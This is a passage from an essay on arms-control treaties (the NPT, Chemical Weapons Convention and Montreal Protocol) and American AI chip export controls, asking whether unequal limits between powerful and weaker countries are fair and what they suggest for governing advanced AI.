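The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, responded by organising the main exporters, including the Soviet Union. They first met in the mid-1970s as the London Suppliers Group, which later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members, who agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. It has been most successful in restricting the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel. In the early 1990s, after inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all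 their nuclear material under inspection.

Many importing countries saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a breach of the bargain in Article IV. They had accepted inspections in return for access to technology, and now a group they didn't belong to was deciding which technology they could have. The suppliers had good reason to tighten the conditions, because the Indian test had shown that the original ones were too weak, but they did so without the importing countries' consent.

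India tested bombs again in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. The best-known defence of the tests is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* by Jaswant Singh (1998), a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister. Singh argued that India had always sought either global disarmament or equal security for all, but the treaty approved the weapons of five countries, which preached disarmament to everyone else. India had a nuclear-armed China on one side and Pakistan on the other. Singh asked why nuclear deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West.

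A critic of India's bomb, writing in the regional magazine Himal Southasian, rejected this as an excuse. The critic argued that India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. India had also long called nuclear deterrence abhorrent, and now it was joining the countries it had criticised.

The critic may well be right about India's motives, but the treaty would be just as discriminatory. Its cut-off date divided countries by whether they had tested by the end of 1966, not by how responsibly they behaved. A defender could say that any later date would have rewarded countries that hurried to test, as Japan hurried to finish the *Mutsu* before the Washington ratios took effect. This is a good reason to have a fixed date, but it doesn't explain why the countries that tested before it should keep their weapons for good.

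In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspections. Suppliers had created the group in response to India's bomb. The exemption let India import reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, accept inspections at the civilian ones and continue its pause in testing.

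Supporters could point out that inspectors would now see more of India's nuclear industry. But the exemption gave a country outside the treaty much of what others had received only by giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which had tested bombs a few weeks after India in 1998, asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The exemption eased India's grievance by moving it closer to the privileged group but left the inequality in place for everyone else.

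### Were the members without bombs safer?

The main defence of the treaty is a comparison with a world in which many more countries have nuclear weapons. The five would still be armed in that world, and a typical country might also have two or three nuclear-armed neighbours. It would have to pay for its own weapons and worry about accidents, theft and surprise attacks. If the unequal treaty prevented this, most of its members are better off with it, even though the five gained more.

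Argentina and Brazil show both the strength and the limits of this argument. They were rivals with ambitious nuclear programmes, and both abstained in the 1968 vote on the treaty. Restraint suited them once each could trust the other. But they built that trust through a joint inspection agency, founded in 1991, and joined the NPT only later. The benefit came from equal duties between neighbours, which the treaty can also provide, but in this case the joint agency provided them first.

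The argument is weaker for countries that face a nuclear-armed rival. Ukraine joined the NPT in 1994 and sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control over the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it, but a government deciding today whether to give up nuclear weapons would be unwise to ignore what happened.

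A deal can also be better than the alternative and still be unfair. Like the follower in the earlier race example, the members without bombs may be better off with an unequal deal than without one, and still be right to complain that the five have taken more than their share.

### Bombs and bomb owners

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The number in 1975 was six or seven, depending on whether India's single test made it a nuclear power. That count includes Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. Today there are nine. Of these, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

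*Durable institution under fire?* reports that more than thirty countries have explored the nuclear option at some point, so it is impressive that only nine have nuclear weapons. The treaty does not fully explain this low number. Kennedy had reason to make his forecast sound alarming, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Such forecasts also tend to count the countries that could build a bomb, many of which might never have wanted one. American guarantees restrained some allies before the treaty existed. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, that restraint would probably have been harder to maintain if other countries had kept building bombs.

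Inspections have a mixed record. Iraq was able to run its secret programme while it was a member because inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice. By October 2021, 137 states had concluded one, and inspectors had never caught a state cheating while its protocol was in force. This is encouraging, but the protocol is voluntary, and a government that plans to cheat would probably not accept it.

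North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only country to have left, and it had received technology and training as a member. The United States proposed making withdrawal harder in 2010, but China and Russia did not support the proposal strongly, and it was not adopted.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than four fifths since 1986, but the timing suggests that Article VI was not the main reason. The total grew for the first sixteen years after the treaty took effect in 1970, to a peak of about 70,000. It fell when the Cold War ended and the two largest powers made agreements with each other, though Article VI may have given them an extra reason to cut. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them in American and Russian hands, as Geo News'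 *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports.

The last of those agreements, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Several nuclear-armed countries are now modernising or enlarging their arsenals. China, which had far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia when they made their cuts, has been building up quickly.

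Governments frustrated with Article VI wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021 and bans all members equally from possessing nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has so far restrained only countries without such weapons. The NPT, by contrast, got the strongest states to sign by letting them keep theirs. The newer treaty may still make nuclear weapons less respectable over time, as its supporters hope, but that effect is hard to measure.

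### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet every five years or so to review the NPT, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The eleventh conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, ended without agreement on one, as did the conferences of 2015 and 2022. In 2022 Russia blocked the text over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

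This time the immediate dispute was over Iran. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 it and Israel began a war against Iran. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade while insisting its programme was civilian. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, although the treaty requires it to accept inspections.

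At the conference, the American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" that had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate answered that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that the Western nuclear powers were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to disarm. Both complaints have some basis in the treaty's bargain. Iran's breach of its inspection duties under Article III is much easier to establish than a failure to negotiate in good faith under Article VI, because only Article III gives inspectors something definite to check. But the attacks gave Iran a reason to fear what inspectors might reveal about its surviving sites, the same problem Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq.

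The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not name the country that blocked agreement. The United States said it had been ready to accept the last draft. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran that the United States had apparently insisted on keeping. By the end, a long passage on Iran's violations and the attacks had shrunk to one disputed paragraph, including a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

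Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute also sank each of the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and argues that these meetings should not focus on such disputes. On that view, the failures are weak evidence of whether members still accept the unequal bargain. The drafts, however, suggest a deeper disagreement over disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators seeking agreement removed or weakened language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. They also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the members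 without nuclear weapons would have received very little on disarmament.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded members that the treaty's legal duties were still in force. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs. When the conference closed, North Korea was still the only country to have left the treaty. The next review is due in 2031.

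## The bans on chemical weapons and on ozone-depleting chemicals

India refused to join the NPT, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons that India would have had to renounce. But it was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which imposes the same ban on every member, and under it India destroyed a stockpile that it had previously denied having. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 likewise requires every country to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though poorer countries get more time. These two treaties are the strongest historical evidence that powerful countries can accept the same limits as everyone else, although neither required them to give up much that they badly wanted.

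### A ban without privileged members

An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries own them. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate with them. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these reservations largely turned the protocol into a promise not to use the weapons first.

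The Convention, which took effect in April 1997, goes much further. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. India's implementing law reproduces the wording of that promise under the title *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*.

During negotiations over the treaty, the United States wanted to keep 2% of its chemical weapons stockpile until every country capable of making such weapons had joined. Developing countries objected that this would repeat the inequality of the NPT. President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, and negotiators finished the text the next year. If the United States had kept some of its weapons, India might still have joined, but its government would have found it much harder to defend destroying its own.

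A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* lists seven countries that declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Syria became the eighth in 2013. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, so the two strongest military powers had by far the most to destroy.

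The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) confirmed that this completed the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world, 72,304.34 tonnes in all. Four countries were still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt has long refused to join unless Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the unequal nuclear bargain has kept Egypt out of a chemical weapons ban that binds all its members equally.

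The deadlines were also equal on paper. Members had until 2007, and the treaty allowed an extension of five years at most. The United States and Russia both got the full extension and missed the extended deadline, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other members let them continue, with extra reporting. There was a good case for this, since both countries were still destroying their weapons, and it is dangerous to burn nerve agents near towns. But a smaller country could reasonably wonder whether the other members would have been as patient with it.

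### Checking an industry that makes poisons

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose so that it can prevent chemical weapons without closing the chemical industry. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. A waterworks may store chlorine to treat water, for example, but an army may not put it in a bomb. The definition also covers a new poison as soon as a chemist invents it. By contrast, a ceiling on the computing used to train an AI model would miss a dangerous model trained with less.

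Inspectors need something more definite to look for. The treaty gives them three lists, called schedules, which determine what members must report and how they may trade:

| List | What it contains | Examples | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and close ingredients with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
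| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Exports need a government certificate of their final use |

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or testing protective equipment. The limit is the same for the United States as for Malta. The convention's restrictions on trade with non-members give countries a reason to join. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly because they would have lost sales to member countries if the United States had stayed out.

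Routine inspections check whether a site's declaration is accurate. The American Chemical Society (ACS) counts over 5,500 such inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared. Trapp, who helped develop the inspection procedures, compares the inspections to statistical spot checks. The strict accounting that works for nuclear material isn't possible for chemicals.

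Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site on another member's territory, even an undeclared one, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 elected members, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. No country has a veto, so the treaty achieved on paper what Baruch had wanted for atomic energy, at least for inspections.

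The negotiators also dealt with the fear that inspectors would learn too much, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Under a procedure called managed access, the inspected country can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Something similar might work in a data centre. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work if a government had something to hide.

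### American exceptions and the Australia Group

The United States promised to accept challenge inspections, but its implementing law of 1998, printed in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets the president refuse inspectors entry to any American facility if the visit might threaten national security. If a site's owner does not consent, a challenge inspection also requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The warrant requirement is easier to defend, because the American constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but the president's power to refuse contradicts the treaty. The United States would also find it hard to object if another government claimed the same power.

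No challenge inspection has tested this exception, but the procedure has gone unused for broader reasons. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection, and in April 2018 it fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites instead of requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the Americans did not send inspectors to the sites if they knew enough to target them.

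Governments have probably avoided requesting challenge inspections partly because the accuser takes a risk. It may have to reveal what its spies know, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim that they have cleared it. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed sites, a research centre at Barzah, in 2017 and seen nothing forbidden. A government may also fear that its rival will request an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge inspection might still deter some cheating, but it becomes less credible the longer nobody requests one.

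The other exception is the Australia Group, a club of supplier countries that coordinate their export controls. Fifteen governments founded it in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had bought materials for its chemical weapons from western countries. Its members are now 42 states and the European Union. They keep common lists of chemicals, equipment and diseases, and promise not to undercut one another's refusals to sell (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*).

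The Australia Group kept its export controls after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, including on sales to countries that had joined the Convention. Non-aligned countries argued that Article XI of the Convention, on economic and technical development, ruled out such barriers. They had given up chemical weapons and accepted inspections, but a group they did not belong to could still treat them as suspects. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, the group admits new members only by consensus, and countries outside it complain that a refusal implies they are seeking chemical weapons.

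The Australia Group answers that its controls help to enforce the Convention. Syria's later conduct supports this, since signing the Convention did not show that its government had stopped wanting the weapons. The group also publishes its lists, and many countries outside it have copied them into their own laws. But countries still disagree about who should write the rules. China put resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology before the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024, which many governments read as criticism of groups like this one. The assembly adopted all three, and every member of the Australia Group voted against or abstained.

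### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations. Ships took the chemicals out of the country during the civil war, and other members destroyed them.

However, Bashar al-Assad's government had kept part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had identified the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any country before. Trapp notes that they can also recommend collective measures, but only the UN Security Council can authorise force, and Assad's ally Russia had a veto there. So although the treaty's rules are the same for every member, its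 strongest punishment depended on a body in which only some countries have a veto.

Inspectors learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets that his government had never declared. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW suspects there were about 100 sites beyond the original 26. The OPCW's members restored Syria's vote that July, and in August the organisation verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Nineteen of the 26 questions about Syria's first declaration remain open. Russia still disputes the findings against Assad. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the investigation. The treaty gave inspectors the same powers before and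 after Assad's fall, so they learned more because the new government wanted them to find the weapons.

Russia is a harder case because Britain holds it responsible for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, about five months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Members added Novichok agents, the family used in the attack, to Schedule 1 the following year. The British government called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026.

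The current dispute is mostly about tear gas, which the treaty permits for police but forbids as a method of warfare. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022. The OPCW had confirmed tear gas in samples from the front but had not established who used it, which it doesn't normally investigate. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian inquiry has now linked one attack, in September 2024, to a Russian drone. Ukraine is not a neutral investigator, but OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the gas. Russia denies using banned weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Reuters) reports that 34 countries and the European Union want the OPCW to identify the perpetrators itself.

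The other members voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023, when it got 65 votes and needed 66. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that it got only 46 in November 2026. This could not happen to the United States or China under the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which gives both a veto. In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, Russia's envoy complained that countries with the same military interests now hold over a third of the seats. If so, they can block most decisions, which need two thirds of the whole Council. But Russia lost its seat in an election under rules it had accepted, and the loss has not visibly changed what its army does.

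### The same end point on a later schedule

The Montreal Protocol faced a different problem. Rich countries had released most of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer. These gases were used in refrigerators, sprays and foams. China and India had hardly begun to use them and wanted refrigerators too. If they had come to use CFCs as heavily as rich countries had, the damage would have continued even if rich countries stopped.

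The original treaty required countries only to cut CFCs by half. Members soon strengthened it, and industrial countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had until 2010. *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) sets out their separate schedule in Article 5. The obligations differed, but an agreed threshold determined which countries got extra time, and all of them had to reach zero. The 5:3 ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, had no date on which Japan would become equal.

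Even with extra time, developing countries hesitated to ratify because of the cost. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes how members created a Multilateral Fund in response. Industrial countries pay into the fund, which covers the additional cost of, for example, converting a refrigerator factory. Industrial countries must also transfer the substitutes on "fair and most favorable" terms. The fund began in 1991 with $160 million for three years, and up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined that year and India the next. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion.

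Developing countries have as many seats on the fund's committee as the countries that pay. The treaty also recognises that their ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology. A country that has done what it can may notify the other members that the help was inadequate, and they must then consider its case before starting proceedings against it. This gave poorer countries some protection against the problem they complained about under the NPT, that they had kept their side of the bargain and the powerful countries had not.

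The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Article 4 bans members from trading with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in some products that contain them, such as refrigerators. But a non-member could get an exemption if it provided data showing that it met the limits. The ban therefore penalized pollution rather than refusal to join.

To see how these tools differ, suppose that giving up CFCs at once would cost a country $100 million and bring it benefits worth $40 million, so it refuses. Giving it ten more years might reduce the cost to $60 million, but joining would still lose it $20 million. If the fund pays the $60 million, the country joins and is $40 million better off. If the others instead cut off trade worth $30 million to it, the country also joins, because losing $20 million is better than losing $30 million. But it is now worse off than before the treaty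 existed, as Mexico was in Gruber's account of the North American trade agreement.

Since the Protocol used all three tools, how much each contributed is hard to say. The fund probably mattered most for China and India, which could make CFCs for their own large markets and had less to fear from a trade ban. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Protocol.

Production and use of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by about 98% since 1990, according to the UN Environment Programme. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could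 detect the problem without inspecting factories because the gas showed up in air samples from other countries, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

### What the strong countries gave up

The great powers had little use for chemical weapons by the time they banned them. A modern army can protect its soldiers with masks and suits, the wind can blow the gas back, and the United States and Russia had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the weapons "obsolete" when the destruction was finished. Giving them up was therefore weak evidence of American sincerity.

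This explanation can be overstated. The United States had started making new chemical weapons in 1987, so its government still saw some use for them. Chemical weapons also still work against people without protection, as Iraq showed against Iran and Assad against Syrian civilians. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench, where the other side can then shoot them in the open. But these cases fit the broader pattern, because the governments that broke the rules or ignored the taboo were those that saw a use for chemical weapons.

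Substitutes kept down the cost of giving up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Some of these were not ready when countries signed the Protocol, but the prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop them. Switching to a different refrigerant also gave a country's rivals no power over it. In Grieco's formula, k was close to zero, so governments could concentrate on what they themselves stood to gain or lose.

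Advanced AI differs on both counts, because every major power wants it and a rival's lead could threaten a country's security. Money can replace a factory, but it is poor compensation for falling behind an enemy. Giving followers more time would be especially difficult. India used its fourteen extra years of CFCs to make more refrigerators, but China could use the same delay on frontier training to overtake the United States if the United States had stopped. The leader could therefore offer such a delay only to countries too far behind to catch up in that time. Trade measures, such as denying chips to non-parties, would also work less well against a country that can make its own.

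I think the lesson applies best to uses of AI that have safer substitutes. A hospital may not need a frontier model to read scans if a smaller, specialised system does it as well, and a fund could help poorer countries buy one. For the most powerful systems, much depends on whether governments believe they could control what they built. If they came to see such a system as a weapon likely to harm its owner, they would lose much less by accepting an equal ban. Governments that expect to control it will see the ban as giving up the most valuable technology they could have.

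## American export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips restrict only other countries, unlike the bans on chemical weapons and CFCs, which also applied to the countries that wrote them. Since October 2022, the United States has decided by itself which chips Chinese companies may buy, while American companies may buy as many of the best ones as they can afford. Defenders say an American lead makes the world safer, but the Chinese government says the controls exist to hold China back.

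The United States limited exports of powerful computers before it controlled AI chips. The Cairo Review reports that the Reagan administration argued for years over whether to sell India a supercomputer, because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. It eventually approved a mid-powered model. The AI controls also allow exports of weaker chips and restrict the best ones, but the government has moved the line between the two several times.

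| Rule | What it measured | Who faced the limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A chip's speed, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips | China |
| October 2023 | A chip's speed, and its speed for its size | China and some other countries, including several in the Middle East |
| January 2025, dropped in May | Total computing power sold to each country | Every country except the United States and 18 allies |
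| January 2026 | A chip's speed, its memory speed and the number sold | China |
| November 2026 | Computing power rented out by data centres | Companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes |

### What each rule measured

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 for speed. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800. BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell a covered chip to China. The rule also restricted the machines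 that make advanced chips.

The condition on data exchange made sense because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together. But Nvidia responded by making chips for China that were nearly as fast but had slower connections. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the data exchange condition in October 2023 and added one for performance density, which is the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density condition, a buyer could have combined several smaller chips to get the same computing power.

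Nvidia designed around this rule too. According to Export Compliance Daily, the new limits covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the first limit's score threshold and the second's density threshold.

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan and Britain, could buy chips freely. China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries could buy none. About 120 other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced caps. For most of them the cap was roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s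 through 2027, although companies could apply for permission to install more. The rule used a published formula to set different obligations for different countries, but the United States wrote the formula alone and placed no cap on itself.

The caps never took effect. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. At the same time, BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, because Huawei might have made them using American technology without permission. The United States was therefore claiming some control over Chinese chips as well as its own.

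### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again. Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the US government 15% of the revenue from their lower-end chips. In December President Donald Trump offered China the much faster H200 for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

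The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case licence review in January for chips that score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. The H200 scores about 15,800, over six times as much as the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier.

The new rule also barred a company from sending China more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The ratio resembles the 60% that Japan accepted in 1922, but Japan negotiated its limit and got a ban on Pacific bases in return. The chip limit was looser than it looks, because it applied to each product separately and did not count the chips China already had or made itself.

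Brookings' *Ball game’s over* reports that Chinese companies had not bought any H200s by mid-May 2026 because the Chinese government objected. By then, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. Nvidia later made what it called limited shipments, but had stopped them by November.

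Chinese companies could also legally use chips they could not buy by renting them in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to end this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre starts using them for these Chinese customers.

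The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals. Congress has not enacted the bill.

Four days after BIS released the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Rediff (2026) reports that he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced ones. American policy at the end of November 2026 was therefore to keep China from buying or renting the newest chips and to license some older ones.

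### Two arguments for unequal limits

In 2022 BIS justified the controls by saying China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, modernise its army and watch its citizens. By January 2026 BIS was citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority". These official reasons have little to do with AI escaping human control. Two well-known essays connect the controls more closely to the dangers of AI itself.

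Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He worries that powerful AI could make dictatorships stronger and longer-lasting, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one, by building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

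The last step relies on what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, so China might join and still be worse off than before. Amodei could reply that a world in which democracies write the rules is better for most people, including most people in China. But that holds only if the coalition keeps its promise to share once nobody can force it to. The three-tier system, which put India and Poland under caps even though both are democracies, was an early sign that it might not.

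In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control the kind of AI the coalition would be racing to build, so even the winner would lose control of it. If he is right, chip controls help only by slowing China down, and they do harm if they encourage the United States to speed up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a different argument. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that any country trying to dominate the world with AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, so their strategy doesn't rely on one country staying ahead. Its section on non-proliferation is mainly about terrorists and other rogue actors. It compares AI chips to the uranium in a bomb and proposes that governments track every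 high-end chip. Exporters would need licences, and chips could check their location and stop working if someone smuggled them. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft.

This is a good argument for tracking chips, but it supports only part of American policy. Alibaba is not a terrorist group, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The nuclear comparison also suggests that China should be a partner. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the NPT, its unequal limits held because the United States and the Soviet Union enforced them together. The United States would need China's help to enforce similar limits on AI, but its chip controls target China.

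### The charge that controls protect a lead

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The ministry accused the United States of stretching national security to suppress Chinese industry and interfere in China's trade with other countries. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in the same article, said domestic politics and rivalry between American departments had produced a hasty rule.

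Some American evidence supports him on the timing. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms and is under investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said this controversy had driven the rule. The scandal may explain the timing, but it does not show that the policy is wrong. Congress had already been working on the rental loophole for months.

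Writing on global justice focuses more on countries that are not America's rivals. The Cairo Review article draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who argues that trade must offer fair gains to all participants. Strict patent rules, for example, can be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones. The article also cites Charles Beitz, who holds that interdependent economies owe each other a fair share of essential resources. On that view, computing power may become as essential to a poor country as energy or water.

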